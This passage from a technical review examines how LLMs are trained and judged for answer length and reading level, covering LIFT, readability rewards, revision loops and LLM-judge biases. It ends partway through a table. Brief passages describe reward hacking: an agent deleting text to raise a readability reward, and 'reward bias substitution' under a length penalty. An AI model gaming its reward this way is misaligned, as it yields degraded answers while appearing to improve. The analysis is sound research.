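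*RLDE* (2026) trains an agent with PPO to edit documents. The agent receives one reward when a paragraph's Flesch Reading Ease improves and another when the text becomes more predictable to GPT-2, an older language model. According to the paper, an agent could exploit such a reward by deleting text.

UPO is less exposed to this problem because it learns only from answers already in the dataset. It can still favour a short or evasive answer from the dataset, but it can't reward a new kind of degenerate text. This also limits how much the model can improve. If the dataset contains only difficult answers to a prompt, UPO has no easy one to learn from, whereas a policy trained with GRPO might write one and be rewarded for it.

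## Training a model to follow a stated length or reading level

Training with UPO gives a model a default style, so it tends to give easier answers whoever is asking. When a user names a word limit, a school grade or an audience, the model should follow that request instead. The same model should be able to explain ear popping in 30 words to a nervous passenger and in 300 to a nursing student. To learn this, it needs training examples in which the better answer depends on the request.

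### Word limits in preference pairs

A prompt such as "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for two sentences or several pages, depending on whether the user is on a phone or writing an essay. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by researchers at Meta and New York University, argues that this ambiguity causes the problems with length. Length corrections such as R-DPO assume that each prompt has one best length. The researchers instead add a length limit to the prompt, such as "Answer the following instruction using 60 words or less."

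Length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT) makes new preference pairs out of old ones. It drops every pair whose answers differ in length by fewer than ten words and turns each remaining pair into two training examples. The first example has a length limit ten words above the longer answer. Both answers meet this limit, so LIFT keeps the rater's choice. The second has a random limit between the two lengths. Only the shorter answer meets it, so LIFT marks that answer as chosen, even if the rater preferred the longer one.

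Suppose a rater chose the 87-word technical answer about ears over the 34-word plain one. The technical answer still wins under a 97-word limit, but under a 60-word limit it is too long, so the plain answer wins. If the rater had chosen the plain answer, it would win under both limits.

The researchers made 5,954 new pairs from 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs without collecting any new labels. The paper reports 1,083 reversed pairs, but that is the number in which the rater had already chosen the shorter answer. By the stated rule, LIFT reverses 1,894. The researchers then ran DPO on the old and new pairs together so that the model would also keep learning from prompts without a length limit.

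The main test added length limits to 802 AlpacaEval prompts. Each limit was the length of the shortest of the answers that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large had given to the original prompt. An answer over the limit lost automatically. GPT-4 compared the others with that shortest answer, without seeing the limit. Leading models of the time often exceeded the limit. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo did so in 49.3% of its answers and Claude 3 Opus in 37.0%.

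The table shows the percentage of answers over the limit, with win rates in brackets.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | LIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 62.6 (0.6) | 65.8 (4.6) | 7.1 (13.6) |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 28.2 (11.3) | 15.1 (10.4) | 2.7 (14.2) |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 71.6 (0.2) | 58.1 (5.0) | 6.1 (11.1) |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 7.0 (22.5) | 7.1 (25.1) | 3.1 (25.6) |

LIFT's higher win rates come almost entirely from keeping to the length limit. Dividing each win rate by the share of answers within the limit gives the win rate among the answers GPT-4 judged. This is 11.9% with DPO and 11.8% with LIFT for the Llama 3 base model, and 13.5% with DPO and 14.6% with LIFT for the Llama 2 base model. The comparison is rough because the two methods kept to the limit on different prompts, but there is little sign that LIFT made the answers themselves better or worse.

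The Llama 3 chat model's average answer grew from 145 to 161 words while its violations fell by more than half. It therefore hadn't just learned to write briefly whenever the prompt mentions a limit, which it could have done because the shorter answer wins in 68% of the new pairs. The researchers also multiplied the limits by factors down to 0.1, which put nearly all of them below 50 words, where the training data had few examples. The Llama 2 base model still broke fewer than 10% of these limits when trained with LIFT, but it broke almost all of the shortest ones when trained with ordinary DPO.

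R-DPO makes answers shorter in general, which is different from training a model to follow a stated limit. With a strong penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$), it cut the Llama 2 base model's average answer from 216 words to 178, but 45% of the answers were still over the limit. LIFT had no consistent effect on length when the prompt set no limit. Its answers were longer than DPO's for the two Llama 2 models and shorter for the two Llama 3 models.

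Keeping to a length limit doesn't guarantee a useful answer. When a user asked for help with handwriting in at most 20 words, the LIFT model replied, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!", which met the limit but gave no advice. With a limit of 40 words, it wrote a 31-word reply that included some tips.

### Exact lengths and product defaults

LIFT trains only on requests that set a maximum number of words, all worded the same way. It doesn't cover minimums such as "write at least 100 words", and the researchers left other phrasings to future work. *LIFEBench* (2025) tests a wider range of instructions. It pairs each of 360 tasks with three kinds of length instruction, one of which asks for an exact length. Each kind is tested at ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese), which gives 10,800 prompts.

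Developers can also state a length policy in the system prompt, which the user normally doesn't see. In its system prompt for Claude 3, Anthropic asked for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex or open-ended ones. This is only a default, since a user may want a short answer to a hard question. According to *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, by 2024 nobody had systematically evaluated how such prompts affect length.

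A developer who knows that a model tends to write too little or too much can sometimes adjust the requested length to compensate. In pilot runs, Zhou and colleagues found that models wrote too little, especially when asked for easy text. They therefore multiplied the requested length by up to 1.4, so when a user wanted 300 words of the easiest text, the system requested 420. If the result was more than 10% too short or 20% too long, the system tried again. With about two attempts per passage, three commercial models, including GPT-5 mini, missed the user's target by 7% to 12% on average.

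### How far prompting gets with reading level

Reading level is harder to request than length. A model can't reach a grade 6 level by counting words, and the word "simple" doesn't correspond to any particular score. Most of the models in recent tests make their text simpler or more complex as requested, but miss the target level.

*RephQA* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025; also titled *REPQA*) tested 25 models by asking them to answer public health questions at grade 6 on Flesch-Kincaid and without medical jargon. Ten of the 12 commercial models wrote below grade 6 in every category of question. GPT-4.1 averaged between 3.7 and 4.7. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote above grade 6, with averages between 7.7 and 9.4. The researchers then gave four open models target grades of 6, 9, 12 and 15. The models' answers scored below every target, and the gap widened as the target rose.

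Zhou and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked for reading passages at five levels. For grades 6–8 and 8–10, the text was about two or three grades too easy. For grades 10–12, it was about six grades too hard, or roughly grade 17. Asking for one level higher could therefore raise the text's difficulty by about ten grades. Only 21% to 32% of passages were in the intended range.

Oh and colleagues report that prompted models write above the level of young children, which is consistent with the other two results. In all three studies, requests for easy text tended to produce text at around grades 4 to 6, which is too easy for a grade 7 reader and too hard for a six-year-old. The studies disagree about difficult text, and they used different models, tasks and prompts, so a correction that works in one setting may make the reading level less accurate in another.

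A more detailed prompt can help a model write at the requested level. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 wrote stories with fewer level errors when the prompt included more detail about the CEFR. Another 2024 study, by Alfter, got better results from a scale of 0 to 4 than from the names of the CEFR levels, but its prompts didn't describe the levels. A bare label such as "B1" may not make clear to a model what the developer means by it.

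### Rewards for reaching a target

Qiu and colleagues also trained models to reach grade 6, using GRPO on 36,060 public health questions. Their reward for an answer is

$$r = -\big(a\,|g - 6| + b\,\rho + c\,\nu\big)$$

where $g$ is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, $\rho$ the percentage of words on a list of 2,058 medical terms, and $\nu$ equals 1 for a trivial answer and 0 otherwise. The weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ are set in advance. The training questions have no reference answers and nothing in the reward checks whether an answer is right.

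To measure accuracy afterwards, the researchers used 533 other questions with answers reviewed by experts. They gave GPT-4o mini each model's answer as a reference text and had it use that text to answer a multiple-choice question on the same point. If the model's answer had left out the relevant fact, GPT-4o mini would be more likely to choose wrongly. They had revised the multiple-choice questions to make them hard to answer from general knowledge alone.

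The table compares prompting with the study's token-level variant of GRPO. The figures are averages over the four question categories, weighted by the number of questions in each.

| Model | Method | Grade | Medical terms (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompting | 6.0 | 3.5 | 77.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Training | 5.8 | 1.9 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Prompting | 4.4 | 3.1 | 74.1 |
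| Qwen2.5 7B | Training | 5.4 | 1.0 | 79.6 |

Qiu and colleagues emphasise that training for readability often lowers accuracy. Compared with prompting alone, the effect of training on accuracy depends on the prompted model's reading level. The prompted Llama already averaged grade 6, so training mostly removed medical terms, and accuracy dropped by 6.6 points. The prompted Qwen wrote too simply. Training brought it closer to grade 6 and raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, perhaps because slightly harder answers had room for more facts. With 533 questions, both differences are a little over twice the standard error, so they are probably real, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

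The Flesch-Kincaid part of this reward has one target for every reader. Song, Anik and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking at the Right Level*, trained models for three kinds of reader, with low, medium or high health literacy. The models wrote replies to health misinformation, such as a Reddit user's claim that mammograms cause cancer by squeezing the breast. Half of the reward came from Flesch Reading Ease, with target ranges of 80–100, 60–79 and 0–59 for the three groups:

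$$r_{\mathrm{read}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{F-L}{s}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{F-R}{s}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the reply's score, $L$ and $R$ are the ends of the target range, and $s$ sets how gradually the reward falls outside that range. The other half of the reward came from GPT-4o mini, which played a reader from the target group and rated the reply from 1 to 5.

The trained models also retrieved evidence from a collection of health documents, filtered to suit the reader. The next table separates the two steps and gives the average distance from the target range in Reading Ease points, with the percentage of factually accurate replies in brackets.

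| Model | Prompting | Retrieval | Retrieval and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.74 (87) | 1.94 (89) | 0.90 (91) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.66 (83) | 1.23 (87) | 2.06 (90) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.55 (54) | 9.02 (66) | 1.31 (71) |

Training helped the smallest model most, since it followed the prompt badly before training. Qwen's replies missed the target by more after training than with prompting, although the paper's text says the trained Qwen performed best on every measure. On Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all of the gain over retrieval was in replies for the middle group, where the average miss fell from 4.45 to 1.50 points. For readers with low literacy, it fell only from 1.30 to 1.21. The accuracy figures come from an LLM judge and 88 test posts, so accuracy differences of two or three points mean little. The trained models had also gone through SFT on existing replies to misinformation,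 which may explain some of the improvement.

The simulated readers seem to have contributed little on the larger models. On Llama 3.1 8B, their average score was 0.75 with prompting and 0.74 after training. If Song and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, a score of 0.75 corresponds to a rating of 4, and the variance was so small that most replies must have received a 4. When every reply in a group gets the same rating, the ratings give GRPO no training signal.

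The simulated readers distinguished between replies meant for different groups. Those with high literacy rated the trained model's replies for their own group 0.75 on average, and its replies for the low-literacy group 0.61. If real readers react the same way, a single easy default would put some of them off, which is a reason to let users request a reading level. In a validation with people from each group, human and simulated ratings correlated at 0.61 to 0.68.

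### Selecting examples by their measured level

A developer can also measure the reading level of existing text and use the result to choose training data. Chen, Hei and colleagues (2025), in *Classic4Children*, did this to adapt four classic Chinese novels for children. They first trained Qwen2 7B with SFT on passages from published children's editions, then had it write four versions of each of 1,000 passages. They ranked the versions by readability score and used pairs whose scores differed enough as training data for DPO.

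English readability formulas don't suit Chinese, so the researchers built a score from three parts. Two of them reward text whose use of common characters and of adverbs and conjunctions is close to that of existing children's editions. The third, with 30% of the weight, rewards brevity:

$$r_{\mathrm{brief}} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{length of the adaptation}}{\text{length of the original}}\right)$$

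DPO raised the average score from 67.9 to 73.0 out of 100. GPT-4o, prompted with one example, scored 68.2. Brevity could account for all of DPO's gain, because shortening every adaptation by a further 17% of the original's length would add 5.1 points. GPT-4o's adaptations were often longer than the original. Such adaptations get no points for brevity and can score at most 70, so GPT-4o's word choice must already have been close to the target, unless many of its other adaptations were short.

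Five adult volunteers rated the results on 200 passages, using a scale from 0 to 2. The trained model scored higher than GPT-4o for concise storytelling (1.78 to 0.95) but lower for preserving the content (1.69 to 1.85). Chen and colleagues also tried checking readability as the model wrote. At every step, the model drafted five continuations of 20 tokens each and favoured the next token that led to the most readable one. This multiplied the computation and added only 0.15 points.

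Oh and colleagues selected examples for SFT instead. They had Llama 3.1 70B answer each question under 54 prompts, which combined six audiences with nine limits on sentence length. No single prompt reliably produced its intended level, so they sorted the answers by measured level and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o mini on each group. Only 71,524 of the 1.29 million answers were easy enough to train the model for grades 1–2.

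The table gives the percentage of answers at the intended level, averaged over four sets of questions.

| School level | GPT-4o mini, prompted | GPT-4o mini, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Grades 1–2 | 2.1 | 59.3 |
| Grades 3–4 | 9.7 | 71.2 |
| Grades 5–6 | 34.2 | 61.0 |
| Grades 7–9 | 54.8 | 63.3 |
| Grades 10–12 | 35.7 | 60.6 |
| College | 19.3 | 54.2 |

The average gain is 35.6 percentage points, but it ranges from 61.5 for grades 3–4 to 8.5 for grades 7–9, so a developer who only needs text for twelve-year-olds gets little from this training. Success also depends on the questions. On real Google searches, the trained models reached the intended level 46.7% of the time for grades 1–2 and 33.5% for college. The same combination of formulas was used to sort the training data and score the results, so these percentages measure how well the models control their scores on those formulas.

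There is less evidence on content quality. The trained models did about as well as the original on multiple-choice science questions, but these don't test whether a model can explain the science to a child. To rate accuracy, survey respondents judged whether each answer addressed the question, which an incorrect answer can also do.

A control code, a label in the input that names the desired level, lets one model write at every level, which avoids training a separate model for each. To produce sentences for language-learning exercises, *Controlled Language Generation for Language Learning Items* (2022) used a classifier to tag every training sentence with a CEFR level, then trained a generator to match the tag. In *From Tarzan to Tolkien* (2024), Malik and colleagues used PPO to train models to target CEFR levels.

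Both approaches depend on how the developer defines a level. *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* (2026) fits a decision tree to 44 measurable features of texts that experts had assigned to CEFR levels. The best tree uses six features: Flesch-Kincaid, Gunning Fog, Coleman-Liau, average word length, variety of vocabulary and density of pronouns. Such a tree defines "B1" by explicit rules that a developer can inspect, but a model trained to satisfy them could still change level by splitting its sentences.

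### Measuring and revising without training

A developer can correct a model's drafts without changing the model. The system of Zhou and colleagues, from September 2026, does this using a mean readability score. If a passage misses its target range, a program prompts the model to replace words, restructure sentences or both, depending on the cause of the mismatch. The program, not the model, evaluates each revision, and accepts it only if the score has moved closer to the target and the content check passes. The process stops after five rounds.

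The content check stops the system from simplifying a text by deleting its difficult parts. It measures how many of the original's names, numbers and keywords survive:

$$\text{fidelity} = 0.45\,R_{\text{names}} + 0.35\,R_{\text{numbers}} + 0.20\,R_{\text{keywords}}$$

where each $R$ is the share that remains. Revisions must score at least 0.72, and some need 0.85. If a revision keeps every name and keyword but loses half of the numbers, it scores 0.825 and passes the lower threshold.

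With this loop, 92.5% to 98.8% of passages reached the target range, after fewer than two rounds on average. GPT-5 mini's success rate rose from 31.6% with a single prompt to 92.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast's rose from 21.1% to 98.8%. Average fidelity was 0.92 to 0.93, well above the threshold.

These percentages measure how well the methods control a computed score, not how hard readers find the text. Zhou and colleagues also point out that with single prompts the model had to write a passage from scratch, while the loop started with an existing text. The content check detects only missing content, so a revision that changes "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" passes.

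The single prompt may also have been a weak baseline. Zhou and colleagues adjusted the requested length to offset each model's tendency to write too little, but they did not adjust the requested difficulty, although the errors there were just as consistent. Asking for an easier level than the one wanted might have narrowed the gap without extra computation.

### When training earns its cost

The loop used between 8,754 and 19,605 tokens per finished passage, depending on the model. A 600-word passage has roughly 800 tokens, so even the model that used the fewest tokens processed more than ten times the length of the text it delivered. This extra processing is negligible for a patient leaflet or textbook passage that is written once and read by thousands of people. The developer can also change the target, the formula or the model without retraining.

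Chat differs because every answer is new. At the lowest of those rates, a million answers would take almost nine billion tokens, and the next million would take as many again. Users would also have to wait for the revision before seeing an answer. Training moves most of this computation to the start, so it becomes more attractive as the number of answers grows. The calculation is only a rough guide, since most chat answers are shorter than 600 words and would take fewer tokens to revise.

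Training also makes sense where prompting hardly works. GPT-4o mini reached the level of grades 1–2 about one time in 50 when prompted, and Llama 3.2 1B was far from its targets until Song and colleagues trained it. A revision loop would start from a poor draft in these cases and need more rounds. The case for training is weak when the target is in the middle of the range and the model is capable. Llama 3.1 8B wrote at grade 6 on average when prompted, and further training made it less accurate.

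Word limits are the easiest constraint to train. LIFT needs only an existing preference dataset and a program that counts words, and the trained model behaves as usual when nobody sets a limit. But a program can count words just as easily after the model answers, so a developer with few users could instead check each answer and ask for a shorter one when it exceeds the limit.

None of these studies compared a trained model with a measure-and-revise loop on the same prompts. The trained models of Oh and colleagues reached their intended level about 62% of the time and the loop more than 90%, but the models answered open questions while the loop edited finished passages, and the formulas and ranges also differed. The two methods can also be combined, with the loop revising only the drafts that miss the target, which would be few if the trained model's first draft is usually on target. The content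 check could then reject simplifications that drop a drug's name or a dose.

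## How judges score length and reading level

Researchers rank training methods by win rate, so a judge's taste in prose can affect which method ranks highest. A judge may choose the longer of two answers because it contains more or because length itself makes an answer look better. Researchers need answers that differ in length but are otherwise equally good to tell which reason applies, and few studies have them.

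### Judges that favour longer answers

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 finding by Saito and colleagues that LLM judges favor longer answers even when a short one would be more appropriate. *EVALUESTEER* tests whether newer judges do the same, using GPT-4o's answers to 24 questions about values, such as whether family is important. Each answer comes in 16 styles, which combine two levels each of verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth.

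Six judges then chose between versions without knowing what the user liked. Four were general language models (GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) and two were Skywork reward models. Five of the six leaned towards the verbose version. Gemini 2.5 Flash significantly preferred the concise one. Ghate and colleagues suspect this is due to training data that favours dense phrasing.

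A verbose rewrite can also add a reason or an example, so the two versions may not have had the same content. The questions asked for opinions, where a longer answer may seem more considerate. The task matters, since Skywork models tended to penalise padding in solutions to maths problems.

When given a user's preferences, the judges could apply those instead of their own. With only the relevant preferences, the best judges picked the right answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 could do this perfectly. With a full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style, accuracy stayed below 75%. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the preferred style, the judges chose the style match about two thirds of the time. A developer who wants a judge to favor brevity should therefore say so in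 a short prompt.

There is less evidence that people favour length for its own sake. In the human-labelled datasets described earlier, people only slightly preferred longer answers, and may have done so because the content was better.

*Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) compares ChatGPT's scores with experts' scores for 99,277 journal articles from the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. ChatGPT scored each article from its title and abstract. Longer abstracts went with higher ChatGPT scores in 22 of 34 subject fields and lower scores in seven. They went with higher expert scores in three fields and lower scores in 12.

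The experts assessed the article itself, while a longer abstract gave ChatGPT more information. ChatGPT's length preference also varied by subject. The correlation was 0.22 in history but −0.31 in clinical medicine, where journals often impose strict word limits on abstracts.

### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrected for this by estimating how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's.

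As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. In simplified form:

$$p(\text{win}\mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta + \psi_x + \lambda\,\Delta_x\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, $\psi_x$ adjusts for the instruction, $\Delta_x$ is how much longer the model's answer is, and $\lambda$ is the effect of length on the judge. Once the regression has estimated these numbers, the benchmark sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities:

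$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sigma(\theta + \psi_x)$$

Suppose model A answers a set of equally difficult instructions. On half of them its answers are 50 words longer than the baseline's, and it wins 55% of the time. On the other half they are 150 words longer, and it wins 73%. Its ordinary win rate is 64%.

The log-odds of winning, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, are 0.2 in the first half and 1.0 in the second. The difference comes from 100 more words, so $\lambda = 0.8$ per 100 words. Subtracting the effect of the first 50 words leaves $0.2 - 0.4 = -0.2$, or a win rate of 45%.

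Now suppose model B writes answers 50 words shorter than the baseline's and wins 40% of the time. If length has the same effect on the judge, the correction adds 0.4 to model B's log-odds and raises its win rate to 50%. This moves model B from 24 points behind model A to five points ahead.

All of model A's answers were longer than the baseline's, so its 45% win rate at equal length is an extrapolation. If the first 50 extra words had no effect on the judge, that rate would be 55%. The correction is most reliable when a model writes some answers longer than the baseline's and others shorter.

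*RainbowPO* reports that controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. The increase suggests that AlpacaEval's LLM judge had been giving length more weight than the voters did. The corrected score may still be biased toward length, because the voters may favour long answers too.

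A correlation across a whole leaderboard is also a weak test for training research, which usually compares versions of one model. For instance, LD-DPO's answers were shorter than standard DPO's, so part of its advantage in length-controlled win rate could depend on the size of the length correction.

### Longer answers that contain more

The regression doesn't show why length raises the win rate. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) proposes that an answer's quality has two parts. The first, "desirability", covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic content, and is independent of length. The second, "information mass", depends on length, and the paper represents it by conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is given the prompt. A sentence that repeats the previous one adds words but hardly any information mass, because a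 reader could have predicted it.

The researchers compared answers that differed in desirability but had the same information mass, then answers that differed in information mass but were equally desirable. They conclude that length affects the judge's verdict by changing the information mass. They still regard the preference for longer answers as a bias that makes evaluations unreliable, and propose a benchmark, AdapAlpaca, to assess content without the influence of length.

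If they are right about the cause, length control can remove real quality along with the bias. The technical answer about ears ends with a 19-word sentence on why people with colds have more trouble. In the example above, 19 extra words lower the log-odds of winning by 0.15, whether they add information or repeat it. That is enough to turn an even contest into a 46% chance of winning.

The correction removes only the average effect of length, so an addition that raises the judge's rating more than most additions do still raises the corrected score. But if nearly all the extra length in a set of answers is useful, the regression will attribute the benefit to length and subtract it. A weakness of conditional entropy is that irrelevant or invented facts are also hard to predict.

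The ordinary win rate describes how the judge responds to the answers users would receive, while the length-controlled win rate is better for checking whether a training method has improved anything besides length. Reporting both, with the average length, lets readers see how much of a gain depends on the correction.

### Reading level

Kousha and Thelwall also measured the readability of the abstracts. ChatGPT's score was the average of scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. The REF had destroyed the experts' scores for individual articles, so the researchers gave each article the average score of the department that submitted it.

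Abstracts with a higher Flesch-Kincaid grade had significantly higher ChatGPT scores in 23 of the 34 fields and lower scores in one. The experts' scores rose with reading grade in nine fields and fell in six, including education, politics and several humanities subjects. In philosophy, the correlation between reading grade and the experts' scores was −0.11.

Departmental averages hide differences between articles, which weakens any correlation with the experts' scores. For six fields, the researchers had a score for each of 500 articles, but these were Thelwall's own estimates, not the panel's. The table gives the rank correlations between these scores and reading grade. Two of the paper's table captions appear to be swapped, so the figures here follow its text.

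| Field | ChatGPT's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Public health | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Allied health professions | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| Psychology | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Biological sciences | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Agriculture | 0.34 | 0.17 |

By the usual approximation, ChatGPT would give the harder of two randomly chosen clinical medicine abstracts the higher score about 61% of the time, and the human scorer would do so about 54% of the time. In biological sciences, the difference between ChatGPT's correlation and the human scorer's is too small to mean much.

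Length doesn't explain the result in clinical medicine, because shorter abstracts scored higher there. Vocabulary may explain more of it. ChatGPT's scores rose with syllables per word in 28 of the 34 fields, while the experts' scores did so in 11.

These are correlations between different articles, so complex language may accompany some other feature that raises ChatGPT's scores, such as advanced statistics. To find out whether the language itself raises the score, researchers would have to rewrite the same abstract at several reading levels and have ChatGPT score each version. Kousha and Thelwall suggest telling the model to ignore style, but they didn't test this.

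There is even less evidence about chatbot answers. Ghate and colleagues deliberately varied reading difficulty, and their judges tended to choose the harder version. The paper's results section reports this preference for all six judges, but its discussion reports a significant effect for only some. The test also used only 24 questions, all about values. People rarely need technical terms to explain why family matters to them, so the result may not apply to questions about medicine or tax.

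Judges may also respond differently if the prompt describes the reader. When Song and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini to act as readers with high health literacy, it rated replies written for that group above simpler ones. None of these studies compared how LLM judges and intended readers rate versions of the same factual explanation that differ in reading grade but not in content or length. Without that comparison, we can't say how much of a rise in reading grade during preference training comes from judges rating difficult prose higher.

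### One verdict for several qualities

Some judging prompts ask for helpfulness, safety and conciseness in a single choice. The judge must then weigh the three against one another, and a simple model of its choice is

$$p(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(w_h\,\Delta_h + w_s\,\Delta_s + w_c\,\Delta_c\big)$$

where each $\Delta$ is the model's lead over the comparison answer in helpfulness, safety or conciseness, and each $w$ is the weight the judge gives that quality. The win rate is one number, so it can't reveal three leads and three unknown weights.

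Suppose all the weights are 1. A method that improves helpfulness by 0.4 and changes nothing else wins 60% of the time. A method that makes answers less helpful by 0.4 but more concise by 0.8 also wins 60% of the time. A developer who sees only the win rates would consider the two methods equally good.

The weights also vary with the judge and the wording of the prompt. This can reverse a ranking, as it did for UPO and DPO when Badrinath and colleagues switched to AlpacaEval's judge. Stating the weights in the prompt would help only if the judge applied them consistently.

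Length control doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. If the prompt tells the judge to prefer concise answers, the regression will associate length with a lower chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero then removes a preference the developer asked for. A developer who wants conciseness to count should score it separately or leave the win rate uncorrected.

### Separate scores for each quality

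In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) scored five qualities separately. They started from an SFT version of the original Llama 7B and trained it with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of general instructions and safety data. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combines the SFT loss with a preference term and needs no reference model. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which generates 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one the PPO reward model scores highest.

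For most qualities, Llama 3.1 70B compared each answer with a reference answer:

- Factuality covers whether the answer is accurate and complete.
- Conciseness covers whether it is specific and suitably brief for the question.
- Safety combines a harmlessness score with the rates of answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.
- Proactivity applies to harmful requests and measures whether the model offers guidance or a safe alternative when it refuses.

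Diversity, the fifth quality, measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ, using automatic metrics instead of a judge.

The table gives results for prompts unlike the training data, with ordinary requests from AlpacaEval and harmful ones from BeaverTails. Most of the judged scores are the percentage of answers rated at least as good as the reference, so ties count as successes. Diversity is scored from 0 to 100.

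| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Safety | Proactivity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.5 | 48.7 | 60.2 | 9.9 | 53.6 |
| Best of 16 | 62.6 | 33.5 | 68.9 | 20.2 | 52.6 |
| PPO | 58.9 | 56.1 | 86.2 | 46.1 | 53.6 |
| DPO | 66.2 | 25.6 | 91.7 | 63.2 | 52.2 |
| KTO | 66.9 | 31.9 | 80.3 | 36.8 | 50.0 |
| ORPO | 62.1 | 44.1 | 71.2 | 22.7 | 55.9 |

All these figures come from sampling at temperature 1.0, where temperature controls how random the answers are. At temperature 0.1, the paper's results for PPO contradict each other. One table gives PPO's conciseness on familiar prompts as 64%, while another implies 31%.

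DPO scores higher than PPO on factuality, safety and proactivity but much lower on conciseness. Janiak and colleagues link DPO's high proactivity to its long answers, which help when a refusal should include advice but are too long for ordinary questions. They consider PPO the best compromise between proactivity and conciseness.

These scores also show how much a single verdict would depend on hidden weights. In a weighted average of factuality, safety and conciseness, with equal weights for the first two, DPO scores higher than PPO only if conciseness counts for less than about 17% of the total.

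PPO's conciseness is surprising, since RLHF usually makes answers longer. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the safety data gave the reward model something other than length to learn from. But best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model produced answers that were much less concise than the SFT model's. Only 12% of its TL;DR summaries were at least as concise as the reference. The reward model therefore probably still gave longer answers higher scores, and something in PPO training kept the answers short. This may have been the KL weight of 0.4, which is ten times the value Singhal and colleagues used, although the two reward models may score on different scales.

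Scoring qualities separately doesn't guarantee that the scores are independent. Across the six rows of the table, factuality and conciseness have a correlation of −0.92. Longer answers may be more complete, or the judge may rate them as more factual because they are long. On TL;DR, where a classifier checked the summaries for unsupported claims instead, PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO all scored between 80.5% and 81.2%. Their conciseness was also nearly equal, so this comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

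Conciseness is the least reliable of the judged scores. Three annotators assessed answers from four other models to 160 prompts, marking each one as either worse than the reference or at least as good. The judge agreed with them on 98.4% of verdicts for safety, 84.8% for proactivity and 77.6% for factuality, but only 63.2% for conciseness. With two possible labels, guessing could produce about 50% agreement.

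The judge's disagreement with people doesn't look random. If it had reversed the human verdict in a random 36.8% of cases, no method could have scored below 36.8% on conciseness, but DPO, KTO and best-of-16 sampling all did. Either the judge's verdicts matched people's more often on these methods' answers, or the judge consistently applied a different standard of conciseness.

The judge's prompt may have added to the confusion. One of its worked examples compares a bare refusal to explain shoplifting with a longer refusal that mentions the legal consequences and offers advice on protecting a shop. The example wrongly labels the longer refusal as more concise and less proactive. LLM judges also disagreed with each other about conciseness. Pairs of judges drawn from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave the same conciseness verdict only 35% to 65% of the time, but agreed on safety at least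 97.5% of the time.

The safety ranking depends on the starting model. With Llama, the DPO model answered 11.0% of the harmful BeaverTails requests and the KTO model 28.6%. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the training with Qwen2, leaving out PPO, the figures were 42.4% for DPO and 16.9% for KTO.

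## What controlling style does to accuracy, confidence and safety

Making an answer shorter or simpler can change its content as well as its style. In one experiment, training with a heavy length penalty made a model less accurate without lowering its confidence. In other experiments, instructions to be brief made many models worse at rejecting false premises, but GPT-4o's short biographies contained a smaller share of errors than its long ones.

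### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

When a developer corrects one bias in a reward, such as a preference for long answers, training may push the policy towards exploiting another of the reward's flaws instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". Their main example is the GRPO experiment with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct described earlier, in which they subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They tested $\lambda$ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds per value and 600 steps per run.

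They then gave every model 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. Each model answered in its own words and stated how likely its answer was to be right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared the answers with the reference answers. The models also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects from MMLU. The table gives averages over the four seeds.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
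|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
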